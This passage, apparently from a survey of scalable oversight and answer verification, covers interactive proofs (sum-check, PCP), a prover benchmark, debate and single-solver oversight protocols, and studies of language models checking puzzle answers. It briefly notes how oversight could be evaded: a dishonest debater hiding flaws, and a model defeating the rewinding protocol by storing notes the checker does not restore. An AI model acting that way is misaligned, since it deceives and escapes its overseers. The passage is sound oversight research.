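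Now suppose the solver claims that there are 4 solutions. It can't send *x* + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, so it might send 2*x* + 1, whose values are 1 and 3. At 5 this equals 11, while the correct message would give 6, so the solver has to justify another false total. It might next send 5 + *x*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. At 3 this gives 8, but the original expression gives −7, so the checker rejects the claim.

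The false claim passes only if the checker picks a value at which a false message agrees with the correct one. The lines 2*x* + 1 and *x* + 1 meet only at 0. If the checker had picked 0 in the first round, the solver could have sent correct messages from then on and passed. The solver therefore has to send its line before the checker picks the random value, because a solver that knew the value in advance could send a false line that crosses the correct one there.

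Real runs do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. This limits the size of the numbers and gives the checker a finite range to pick from. With the prime 2<sup>61</sup> − 1, about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>, a false count for the two-variable formula passes with probability at most two in 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>.

For a longer formula, the solver multiplies the expressions for the separate clauses, using 1 − *x* for "not *x*". With 100 variables and 400 three-entry clauses, the solver sends 100 messages containing at most 1,300 coefficients in total. The prime should exceed 2<sup>100</sup>, the largest possible count, because otherwise a wrong count could leave the same remainder as the right one. The chance of accepting a false count is then below 10<sup>−27</sup>. The same conversation can prove that a formula is UNSAT, which means that its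 count is 0.

Sum-check makes a count easy to check, since the checker does far less work than reading a two-petabyte proof would take. It doesn't make the count any easier to find, because the solver still has to compute its messages, and the first message generally requires summing values over about 2<sup>99</sup> assignments for each coefficient.

### Encodings that spread an error

Sum-check catches a small lie because the lie affects almost every value the checker could pick. The correct first message has the values 1 and 2 at 0 and 1, and the false one has 1 and 3, so they differ in one entry out of two. Extending both lines to all the numbers modulo 7 gives a longer table:

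| *x* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* + 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 2*x* + 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The two rows now differ in six of seven places. With a large prime they would still agree in only one place, so checking one place at random would almost certainly show that they differ.

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved in the 1990s, extends this idea to whole certificates. A program can rewrite any certificate for a claim in NP so that a checker can read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits and still reject a false claim at least half the time. This avoids the weakness of spot checks on ordinary clauses, which can easily miss a single violation.

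Similar encodings exist for much longer proofs, including UNSAT proofs, but somebody still has to produce the proof and encode it. The checker must also know that the solver fixed the whole encoded proof before learning which parts the checker would read.

### Language models as provers

Shu and colleagues built a benchmark, Merlin-Bench, to test whether language-model agents can carry out such proofs. It has 100 cases. In 36 of them, the agent sends one certificate, such as a flow with a matching cut. In another 40, the agent exchanges messages with a checking program. These include sum-check on problems with 288 to 400 variables and the game with two graphs. In the last 24, the agent must write a proof that an existing checker accepts, using Lean for mathematics, Dafny for programs, or a DRAT checker for UNSAT claims about circuits. Agents could write and run code, and had ten minutes and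 one attempt per case.

The table gives the number of cases passed by seven of the models.

| Model | One certificate (36) | Conversation (40) | Existing checkers (24) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 | 12 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 16 | 10 | 9 | 35 |
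| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

The conversations separated the models most clearly. An agent could fail one because it didn't find a workable method, or because it mishandled the exchange, for example by sending a malformed message or losing track of earlier ones. GPT-5.6-Sol mishandled the exchange in 44% of its failed conversations, and GPT-5.6-Terra did so in 58%. Practical advice, such as recording the checker's messages and saving time for the final submission, raised Terra's passes from 9 to 14. An explanation of how the instance was built, with a strategy for solving it, raised them to 22.

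That explanation helped because each case contains hidden structure that makes the solver's computation feasible. The sum-check cases have at least 2<sup>288</sup> assignments, so an agent that missed the structure could not have computed its messages by brute force. The researchers kept a case only if GPT-5.6-Sol could complete it when given the structure and a reference solution, a requirement that may favour Sol in the comparison. They also required at least one weaker model to fail.

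The benchmark's claims are all true, so the scores measure how often agents can prove true claims, not how often they try to prove false ones. The protocols do limit the chance that such an attempt succeeds to less than one in eight million. Shu and colleagues propose a version in which the agent tries to prove both a claim and its opposite, and scores only if the checker accepts exactly one. This test could include open mathematical problems, because the experimenter would not need to know the answer. Shu and colleagues have not yet scored any models this way.

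### When the task depends on human judgement

Merlin-Bench's protocols require the whole task to be written as a formula, a circuit or some other mathematical object. In the last step of sum-check, the checker evaluates the formula at values other than 0 and 1, such as 5 and 3. If part of the task is asking a lawyer whether a contract clause is acceptable, no question to the lawyer corresponds to those values. Computer scientists model a source of answers like the lawyer as an oracle, which a program can question but not look inside.

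Debate is one way to handle oracles. Two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. A dishonest debater may split a simple question into parts so difficult that its opponent can't find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the opponent instead assigns a probability to each part. The first debater must then show that one of these probabilities is wrong, and loses if it can't. To win with a correct answer, it needs a stable argument, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't change the conclusion. If it has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects the correct answer.

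Debate usually relies on one of the models arguing for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, drop this assumption and use a single untrusted solver. No efficient protocol of this kind can work for every task, because the checker has to verify all of the oracle's answers when the output depends on each of them. They therefore assume the task is robust, meaning its output stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers change.

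In one version of their protocol, the solver commits to a full list of questions and answers, using a cryptographic code that prevents later changes. It then proves that the computation gives the claimed output if those answers are right. The checker then asks the oracle a random sample of the questions. Suppose a task uses 10,000 human judgements, and its output is still correct if up to 1% of them are wrong. If more than 1% of the listed answers are wrong, a sample of 200 misses all the wrong ones at most about 13% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 at most about 0.004%.

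The result of a vote with a 60% majority is robust because changing any 5% of the votes leaves it the same. Many puzzle claims lack this robustness, since a single false clause makes an assignment wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest adding robustness by rephrasing questions or asking several people. This helps with occasional slips, but if the reviewers share a mistaken belief, the protocol will confirm the output based on it.

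They also give a protocol that needs no robustness and asks the oracle only one question. The oracle must behave like a low-degree polynomial, so that one random question can expose a false set of answers, as in sum-check. A database can be converted into this form, but there is no obvious way to convert a person's judgement.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the robustness assumption but needs it only for the input being checked. In the voting example, Chen and colleagues' definition would fail because some other input could produce a close vote, but under the newer definition only the closeness of the present vote matters.

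Their protocol relies on the checker's control of the machine that runs the AI model. The model computes a long encoded proof but doesn't send it. The checker saves the model's state, asks for one small part of the proof, then restores the saved state and asks for another. Because the restored state contains no record of the earlier question, the model can't adapt its answers to the combination of questions. This replaces the cryptographic commitment, but it fails if the model can store notes somewhere the checker doesn't restore.

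Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on computations that queried a small image classifier up to 67 million times. The checker typically queried it about 76 times. Checking became faster than repeating the computation at about seven million queries, and took an eighth of the time at 67 million. These times exclude a one-off step in which the checker processes a description of the computation. The classifier, which recognises handwritten digits, stood in for a human judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether real judgement tasks are robust enough.

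Both single-solver protocols require the checker to have a description of the computation, even if the checker lacks the resources to run it. For a contract review, the description would be a written procedure that specifies which questions to ask the lawyers and how to combine their answers. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check a task for which nobody can write such a procedure.

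## How accurately language models check puzzle answers

Interactive proofs have proven limits on how often the checker errs. A language model that judges puzzle answers has no such guarantee, so experimenters have to measure its error rates and decide whether it is accurate enough to use.

### Verifier gain

Verifier gain is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all the solver's answers that are correct. If a solver is right with probability *p*, and the checker has a false rejection rate *r* and a false acceptance rate *a*, then

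gain = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*] − *p*

The numerator is the share of answers that are correct and accepted. The bracket adds the share that are wrong and accepted. Lu and colleagues introduced the measure because a checker's plain accuracy can be a poor guide to its usefulness. Suppose a solver gives 100 answers, of which 80 are correct:

| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Accepted answers that are correct | Gain, in points |
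|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Lenient | 80 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 85% | 84% | +4 |
| Strict | 50 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 69% | 98% | +18 |

The lenient checker is the most accurate of the three, but 15 of the 95 answers it accepts are wrong. The strict checker accepts 51 answers, only one of them wrong, but it also rejects 30 correct answers. Gain doesn't include those rejections, so a study should also report the two error rates.

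Gain depends on the solver too. A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a gain of 15 points if the solver is right 10% of the time, 25 points if it is right 50%, and 6 points if it is right 90%. A higher gain on one task than on another therefore doesn't mean that the model checks the first task better.

Lu and colleagues also interpret gain as the improvement from asking the solver repeatedly until the checker accepts an answer. That is exact only if the puzzles are about equally hard. Suppose the solver gets one puzzle right 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the checker accepts every correct answer and 20% of wrong ones. Over both puzzles, 83% of accepted answers are correct, a gain of 33 points over the solver's 50% average. But most of the accepted answers are for the easy puzzle. If the solver keeps trying each puzzle until the checker accepts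 an answer, it is right 98% of the time on the easy one and 36% on the hard one. The average is 67%, an improvement of only 17 points.

In their own test of 144 pairings of 12 models, with up to ten attempts per problem, pairings with a higher gain improved more, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three. So gain is a good way to rank pairings, though it may overstate how much each one improves.

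### GPT-4 as a checker

The best-known negative results concern GPT-4, a model from 2023. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had it colour 100 small graphs, using no more colours than each graph needs. In the self-checking version, GPT-4 judged its own colouring in a separate query and pointed out any mistakes it found. If it rejected the colouring, it tried again with a prompt that included the criticism and all earlier attempts, until it accepted a colouring or reached 15 rounds.

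The researchers ran the same comparison on three other tasks. In the Game of 24, the solver uses arithmetic to combine four numbers to make 24. In Blocksworld, it plans moves to rearrange a set of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld disguises the Blocksworld task by renaming everything in it. The table gives the percentage of instances solved.

| Method | Graph colouring | Game of 24 | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
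|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 16 | 5 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 2 | 3 | 55 | 0 |
| Exact checker replies yes or no | 38 | 36 | 60 | 10 |
| Exact checker names the first error | 37 | 38 | 87 | 8 |
| 15 fresh attempts, with an exact checker | 40 | 28 | 68 | 9 |
| Most common of 15 answers | 14 | 6 | 42 | 4 |

GPT-4 lost nearly all of its correct answers on graph colouring when it checked its own work. An exact checker more than doubled its score, and the type of feedback made little difference. GPT-4 scored 38% with only a yes or no, 37% when the feedback named one error, and 34% when it listed every error. It scored 40% when it was asked the original question 15 times, with no feedback or memory of earlier attempts, and an exact checker picked out any correct colouring. Most of the improvement therefore came from having several guesses and a reliable way to recognise a correct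 one. On Blocksworld, by contrast, GPT-4 gained 15 points by checking itself, and naming the first error helped far more than a yes or no.

To measure checking separately, the researchers gave GPT-4 500 colourings, five for each graph. As in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, one was correct, one was changed at a single point to make it wrong, and one was random. A fourth used too many colours but broke no other rule, and GPT-4 itself produced the fifth. Eighteen of GPT-4's own colourings were correct, so the set contained 118 correct colourings and 382 wrong ones. The original prompt asked for a short confirmation or a list of errors. A later version asked GPT-4 to reason step by step first.

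| | Original prompt | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong colourings accepted | 25 of 382 (6.5%) | 41 of 382 (10.7%) |
| Correct colourings rejected | 113 of 118 (95.8%) | 71 of 118 (60.2%) |
| Accuracy | 72.4% | 77.6% |
| Accepted colourings that are correct | 5 of 30 | 47 of 88 |
| Verifier gain, in points | −7 | +30 |

GPT-4 judged the colourings with 72.4% accuracy, while a checker that rejected everything would have scored 76.4%. Only 5 of the 30 colourings that GPT-4 accepted were correct, or 17%, compared with 24% of the whole set. With only 30 acceptances, that difference is well within chance, so the safest reading is that GPT-4's approval carried no information about whether a colouring was correct.

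Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by only five points but raised the gain from −7 to +30, so accuracy alone doesn't show most of the change.

Even with the better checker, the self-checking loop still scored 0% with the step-by-step prompt. This is odd because GPT-4 coloured 16 graphs correctly at the first attempt. If it had accepted 40% of those, as it did in the separate test, it would have kept about six. A likely explanation is that the error rates from the test set don't apply to GPT-4's own colourings, which made up only a fifth of that set. Similarly, in the Game of 24, GPT-4 correctly judged 95.5% of random expressions but only 71% of those it had written itself.

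Mystery Blocksworld shows that a checker can have a high gain and still be useless. GPT-4 accepted five of 500 plans, and three of the five (60%) were correct. Since 21% of all the plans were correct, the gain is 39 points. But GPT-4 rejected 100 of the 103 correct plans, and its score fell from 4% to zero in the self-checking loop.

### Four-by-four Sudokus

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, use a measure closely related to verifier gain, called the generation-verification gap. They calculate it for each puzzle and then average the results, which avoids the distortion from mixing easy and hard puzzles. They also define a relative version, which divides the improvement on each puzzle by the room left for improvement, because a solver that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point.

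One of their tasks was a set of 288 four-by-four Sudokus, each with a single solution. The digits run from 1 to 4, and a checker only has to test 12 groups of four cells. Each model wrote 128 answers to every puzzle and judged each answer once. Replies were limited to 512 tokens. All but two of the models were base models, which have no further training to follow instructions. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct before and after each model filtered out the ones it judged wrong.

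| Model | All answers | Accepted answers | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 72B Instruct | 8.15 | 31.12 | +22.97 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.82 | 25.81 | +16.99 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.68 | 7.18 | +5.50 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 2.02 | 3.25 | +1.23 |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 2.67 | 2.74 | +0.07 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.63 | 0.79 | −0.84 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.86 | 0.00 | −0.86 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 4.48 | 2.73 | −1.75 |

Only some of the largest models improved much. Among the models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, only Yi-1.5 6B had a gap above 0.25 points, at 0.59. Models that were better at solving puzzles were not always better at checking answers. Yi-1.5 34B solved these puzzles more than twice as often as Llama-3.1 70B, but the answers it accepted were worse than its average.

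Many of the smaller models did improve by checking their answers to school mathematics problems. Song and colleagues suggest that the training data for those models included plenty of mathematical checking but little checking of Sudokus. They didn't test this explanation.

### Checking by the same model or a different one

Both of these studies mainly had models check their own work. *Beyond Solving* (Lu et al., as listed by ICLR 2026) also tested how well models check each other. It used 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks: 3-SAT, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, two sets of mathematics problems, and four sets of questions that test general or specialist knowledge. Every checker had to reason step by step before labelling an answer correct or incorrect.

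The main comparison covers 21 models, all trained further after the base stage, from four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, and Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

Models that solved more problems were also more accurate checkers. But when checking their own answers or those of models in the same family, better solvers accepted a larger share of the wrong answers. When checking answers from other families, they accepted a slightly smaller share. Verifier gain was largest when models checked answers from other families and smallest when they checked their own, where better solvers gained no more than weaker ones. This is a reason to have a different kind of model check the answers, especially if the solver is a strong reasoning model.

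One reason may be that reasoning models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the solvers' answers for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". They found at least one in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 and 73% of those from the DeepSeek family, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Further self-checking would then catch few additional errors. This measure is crude, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything, and other differences between the four families could also explain the result.

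The researchers also compared base models with versions of the same models that had been trained further. The further training made Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 better at solving puzzles, but they also accepted more of their own wrong answers. Their gain fell when they checked their own answers and rose when they checked answers from other model families.

### Similarity and false acceptance

A model might overlook its own mistakes because it finds the same reasoning convincing when it reads it back. If so, a model checking another model's work should also be easier to fool when the two write similar solutions. Lu and colleagues tested this with 12 models, excluding self-checking, which left 24 solver-checker pairs within model families and 108 across them. They used a separate program to turn each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close the solver's and checker's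 solutions to the same problems were.

In both groups, the checker accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear pattern.

A second measure of similarity was the probability the checker assigned to the solver's text. As similarity rose, false acceptances again increased both within and across families. Gain again fell across families but rose very slightly within them.

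These are correlations, and some of the apparent effect of similarity may come from the solver's strength. Two strong models will often write similar solutions because both are often right, and Zhou and colleagues found that a strong solver's remaining mistakes are harder to detect. An experimenter could use puzzles to separate similarity from strength, by showing checkers bare assignments that all violate the same number of clauses, some written by a similar model and some by a program.

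Lu and colleagues also count a base model and its further-trained version as different families, and the DeepSeek models are descended from Qwen. Some of their cross-family pairings are therefore between closely related models, which would tend to make the advantage of a checker from another family look smaller than it is.

### Why gains were higher on 3-SAT and Sudoku

Gains were higher on 3-SAT, Sudoku and the two sets of mathematics problems than on the other tasks, whether models checked answers from themselves, their own family or other families. Lu and colleagues use complexity theory to explain the puzzle results, because solving 3-SAT and Sudoku can take exponential time while checking a solution takes polynomial time.

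This explanation fits poorly because the puzzles were so small. The formulas had between two and eight variables and between two and eight clauses, and the Sudokus had 12 empty cells out of 81. These are close to the smallest puzzles of their kind, so worst-case growth matters little for them.

The sample formula in their appendix has four variables and six clauses, all containing *d*, so setting *d* to true solves it whatever the other three values are. Half of the 16 possible assignments are solutions, so random guessing would take two tries on average. Other formulas of this size aren't much harder. If each clause has three different variables, a random assignment satisfies two random clauses 77% of the time and eight random clauses 34% of the time. Averaged over all the sizes in the test, a random guess is right about half the time.

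A Sudoku with only 12 empty cells has fewer than two gaps per row on average. Many of these cells are the last gap in their row, column or box, so the solver only has to fill in the missing digit, and each filled cell makes the others easier. A full check of the finished grid has to test 27 groups of nine cells. With so few gaps, checking could easily take more work than solving.

The other tasks don't fit the explanation well either. The mathematics problems are in the high-gain group, even though a checker usually has to work out their single-number answers again. Matrix multiplication has a purely mechanical check but isn't in that group. For 4×4 matrices, even Freivalds' check saves little over multiplying again.

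A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that the puzzles and mathematics problems contain everything the checker needs. A model can go through the clauses or redo the calculation, and a careful second pass may catch a mistake in the first. But if a question depends on a fact the model doesn't know, reading someone else's answer won't supply it. Lu and colleagues make this point about the knowledge questions. Some of the pattern may also come from differences in how often the solvers were right, because the same checker can produce very different gains with different solvers.

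Gains on larger puzzles are hard to predict. Solving would become much harder, which leaves more room for a checker to help, but the checker would also have more clauses to misread. A checker that misjudges 1% of clauses would reject almost every correct assignment to a 427-clause formula, but only about 8% of correct assignments to an eight-clause one. Results from eight clauses therefore can't show that a model would be a useful checker at 400.

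### Tests of newer models

In a more recent study, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave 12 models random 3-SAT formulas with proposed assignments to judge. The smallest model, Ministral 3B, could solve only 2.6% of the formulas itself. The table shows the percentage of 2,287 wrong assignments that each of five models rejected when it had to answer in one word and when it could write out its working.

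| Model | One word | With working |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.5 | 99.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.8 | 100.0 |
| Ministral 3B | 99.7 | 97.8 |

The one-word column is almost useless as a measure of skill. When Kawada and Kellis also counted how the models judged correct assignments, ten of the 12 did no better than chance. A model that rejects 99.7% of wrong assignments but still performs at chance must also be rejecting nearly all the correct ones.

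With room for working, 11 of the 12 models rejected at least 90% of the wrong assignments. These figures alone can't rule out blanket rejection either, but in a separate test, models judged individual clauses, with true and false ones given equal weight. Eleven models scored between 67% and 100%, where guessing would give 50%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 53%. Ministral 3B was among the 11, so it could judge clauses better than chance even though it could hardly solve any of these formulas. This is much better evidence for a gap between solving and checking than the results on the eight-clause formulas. However, these models usually didn't act on their own verdicts.

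Even a model that judges 90% of clauses correctly would be a poor checker of long formulas, because each additional clause is another chance to make a mistake. No published test appears to report both how often the strongest models of 2026 accept wrong answers and how often they reject correct ones on formulas with hundreds of clauses.

How those models solve puzzles gives some indirect evidence of how well they check answers. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* reports results on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard nine-by-nine grids. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 solved none of 200 puzzles. By October, GPT-6 Astra solved 68% of a smaller sample of 50. Most of the wrong grids that models returned broke the rule for a row, column or box, an error that a single pass over the grid would have revealed.

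The same models also had to mark the shortest path through each of 50 mazes drawn on a 30-by-30 grid. According to *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), each model returned a malformed grid for 16 to 18 of the mazes, almost always because one row had 29 characters instead of 30. A program would easily detect the short row, but counting characters is difficult for a language model because it reads text in larger pieces. A model may also have detected an error but had no better answer to submit.

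A model that can run code can check an answer by writing a program instead of reading through the answer itself. A Sudoku checker takes a few lines, but checkers for less clearly defined tasks are still hard to write. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on writing checkers for the work of AI agents, such as code and calls to software tools. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall.

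Like GPT-4 with graph colourings, all 19 models rejected valid solutions more often than they accepted invalid ones. In most of these wrong rejections, the checker explicitly failed the solution rather than crashing or giving no decision. On average, the checkers accepted 40% of valid solutions for code, compared with 79% for tool calls. These tasks have many acceptable solutions and no short list of rules, so a checker can easily reject a solution for not meeting a requirement that was never part of the task.

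## What happens when imperfect checks guide a solver

A checker affects the outcome only when something acts on its judgement. A model may check a proposed answer before using it, or a program may use a model's scores to decide which steps need a better check. Developers can also train the solver on a checker's acceptances and rejections. In each case, the outcome depends on more than the checker's error rates.

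### Using an answer the model could reject

Kawada and Kellis tested whether their 12 models would use 3-SAT assignments that the models could reject when asked to check them. They asked each model to solve a formula and included a suggested assignment, either from the user or as the output of a tool. The model could return a different assignment, and most of the formulas had several solutions.

In 236,820 trials per model, the suggested assignment broke at least one clause, but every model returned it at least 93% of the time. Qwen3-32B had rejected every wrong assignment in the separate checking test, yet it returned all of those assignments when asked to solve the same formulas. Ministral 14B followed wrong suggestions least often, but it found a solution of its own in only 779 trials, or 0.3%. The two Llama models with 70 billion parameters never found one. The models returned these wrong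 assignments after a single mention, whereas in the yielding study a user repeated the wrong answer three times.

Ministral 3B returned between 99.3% and 99.6% of the wrong assignments, regardless of how many clauses they broke. It returned 99.8% of those from a tool and 99.0% of those from a user.

Kawada and Kellis conclude that checking an answer and using that check in one's own answer are separate abilities. They also looked for this separation inside the models, using arithmetic problems. The last digit of a sum or product depends only on the last digits of the numbers involved, so checking it quickly rules out some wrong answers. They could tell from Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity, with 84% accuracy, whether a suggested answer had the right last digit, but altering that activity hardly changed the model's answer. In the small Gemma 4 E4B, they could read this with only 75% accuracy,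 but altering the activity did change the answer.

However, the SAT result is weak evidence because the solving prompt gave the models little chance to check anything. It required a truth value for every variable without any working, and the researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes. The high checking scores came from a different prompt, which allowed up to 4,096 tokens of working. Most of the models could judge single clauses, but the one-word test showed that they could not judge whole assignments. Judging a whole assignment in one word means combining the results for all the clauses without writing any of them down. A model asked to solve the formula under the same restriction may have had no reliable judgement to guide it.

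Copying the suggestion may also have been the best available guess, since the prompt didn't allow the models to decline. On arithmetic problems that the models almost never solved alone, a slightly wrong suggestion raised the share of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems that they usually solved, the same kind of suggestion lowered that share from 76% to 22%.

Tests with physics problems and DNA sequences did let models write out their working while solving, but 10 of the 12 models wrote very little, with a median of at most 33 tokens. In most of these tests, a model was about as likely to use a wrong answer that it had rejected as any other wrong answer. Rejecting an answer clearly reduced its use in only one type of task, matching a DNA strand to its complement letter by letter, which was also the easiest to check. Gemma 4 31B was the only model that often worked through the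 problem first. On circuits and DNA reading frames, it used 93% of wrong suggestions when it had to answer immediately. When it could write out its working, it used 45% in the third of trials where it wrote the least and 21% in the third where it wrote the most.

When a model repeats a suggestion in answer to an open-ended question, it may agree with the suggestion, and nobody can be sure that it is wrong to do so. In the SAT experiment, the exact checker had already established that each assignment was wrong, and the researchers could compare how the same model checked an assignment with how it used it. But the checking and solving took place in separate conversations. The experiment didn't test what would happen if a model could work through the clauses before answering, or if it first saw its own rejection of the assignment.

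The arithmetic tests also support using a different kind of model as the checker. All nine models tested were more likely to adopt a wrong number if it was a mistake they often made themselves. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time, compared with 6% for similar wrong numbers.

### When a cheap check is enough

If a model doesn't reliably act on its own checks, a program can act on them instead. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) tested such a program on four-by-four Sudokus. GPT-4o-mini filled in the grid one digit at a time. DeepSeek-Chat, the cheap check of the title, scored each digit from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be right. The program then accepted the digit, rejected it, or called an exact checker that compared the digit with the puzzle's only solution.

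The exact checker needs the solution because a digit can break no rule when it is placed and still be wrong. Suppose the top row begins 1, 2, its last two cells are empty, and there is a 3 further down the third column. Putting a 4 in the last cell may break no rule, but it leaves only a 3 for the third cell, and that column already has a 3.

The program uses two thresholds. It accepts digits that score above the upper one, rejects digits that score below the lower one, and calls the exact checker for those in between. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of digits scoring 0.7 are right. If accepting a wrong digit is as bad as running ten exact checks, accepting is better than checking only when the score is above 0.9. If rejecting a right digit is as bad as running four exact checks, rejecting is better than checking only when the score is below 0.25.

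Calibration alone doesn't make a checker useful. If the solver is right 60% of the time, a checker that scores every digit 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but under these assumptions the program would send every digit to the exact checker. The imperfect checker saves work only if many of its scores are close to 0 or 1.

Real scores may not be calibrated, so the program adjusts its thresholds as it runs. Suppose the target is a false acceptance rate of 5%. Each time the exact checker finds a wrong digit, the program raises the upper threshold if the digit scored above it and lowers the threshold if it didn't. The upward step is 19 times as large as the downward step, so the steps balance when 5% of wrong digits score above the threshold. The lower threshold works the same way for right digits and false rejections.

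The adjustment would fail if the program had no exact results for the digits it accepted or rejected outright, so the program also sends a small random share of them to the exact checker. If it sends one in ten, each of those digits counts ten times in the adjustment.

With a target of 10% for both kinds of error, the thresholds ended at 0.80 and 0.24, and the error rates were 10.0% and 10.1%. With a target of 5%, the thresholds ended at 0.99 and 0.15, and the error rates were 5.4% and 5.3%. Halving the target increased the width of the score range that needed an exact check from 0.56 to 0.84.

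The table shows how many puzzles the system solved at different targets. In the first row, the system took the highest-scoring of several proposed digits at each step and never used the exact checker.

| Target for each error rate | Puzzles solved (%) | Exact checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap checker only | 33.6 | 0 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 39.0 | 1.24 |
| 5% | 42.1 | 2.06 |
| 1% | 43.1 | 2.87 |
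| 0.1% | 43.1 | 3.31 |
| Exact checker only | 44.2 | 5.32 |

With a 1% target, the system solved almost as many puzzles as it did with the exact checker alone, using 46% fewer exact checks. Tightening the target to 0.1% required more checks and solved no more puzzles. Even with the exact checker alone, the system left more than half the puzzles unsolved, because the checker could only reject wrong digits and GPT-4o-mini still had to propose the right ones.

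The savings were smaller on the hardest set of mathematics problems in the same study. The system reached 60% accuracy with two strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 strong checks when it checked everything. DeepSeek-Chat's scores separated right and wrong answers less clearly on these problems than on easier ones. Kiyani and colleagues didn't publish the same analysis for Sudoku.

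### Errors that later steps build on

Setting the same target for both error rates isn't necessarily the best choice when a solver works step by step. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verify to Amplify* that a solver may build on a wrong step that the checker accepts, but if the checker rejects a right step, the solver often only has to try again.

Suppose a puzzle needs ten digits, and the solver proposes the right digit 30% of the time. The checker accepts 80% of right digits and 5% of wrong ones, and the solver tries again after every rejection. An accepted digit is then right 87% of the time, and all ten are right 26% of the time. Halving the false rejection rate raises that last figure to only 30%, while halving the false acceptance rate raises it to 49%. These figures assume that the solver can try as often as necessary. With a strict limit on attempts, false rejections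 would matter more.

The checker's decisions also change which steps it sees next. Balcan and colleagues prove that a checker trained only on recorded solutions can do much worse than one trained on the situations its own decisions produce. In their example, one false rejection leads the solver to a kind of mistake almost absent from the recordings. Error rates from a fixed test set can therefore be misleading, as they apparently were for GPT-4's self-checking loop.

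Kiyani and colleagues update the thresholds during use instead of relying on a fixed test set. They prove that, with high probability, each error rate stays within a margin of its target however the solver behaves. But the margin shrinks slowly. With one audit in ten and the step size from the 5% run, their formula gives a margin of about 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong digits and 3 points after 100,000, at 95% confidence. The measured error rates were much closer to their targets. The guarantee also covers only the average over all digits, so the mistakes could still be concentrated in the hardest puzzles.

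Because each Sudoku had a known solution, the researchers could count every wrong digit that the program accepted without an exact check. On an open-ended task, random audits would catch only a few of these errors, and the rest would go unnoticed. The study's assumption that the exact check uses more resources is artificial, because comparing a digit with a stored solution takes far less computing than asking DeepSeek-Chat for a score.

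If an expert replaced the exact checker, the checks really would be expensive, but the expert would also make mistakes. The program would adjust its thresholds to match the expert's judgement, even where the expert consistently approved wrong answers. The Sudoku experiment didn't test this.

### Training on a check that can only refute

Training environments with exact checkers can safely reward every accepted answer. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies training with checks whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances are not. One of its tests uses ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles like the earlier one about the Dane, the Swede and the Pole. The check confirms that an answer has the right format and uses permitted values but ignores the clues.

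A check like this can accept many wrong answers. In the three-house example, there are six ways to place the nationalities and six ways to place the pets. If the check requires only that each nationality and each pet appear once, it accepts all 36 combinations, although just one fits the clues.

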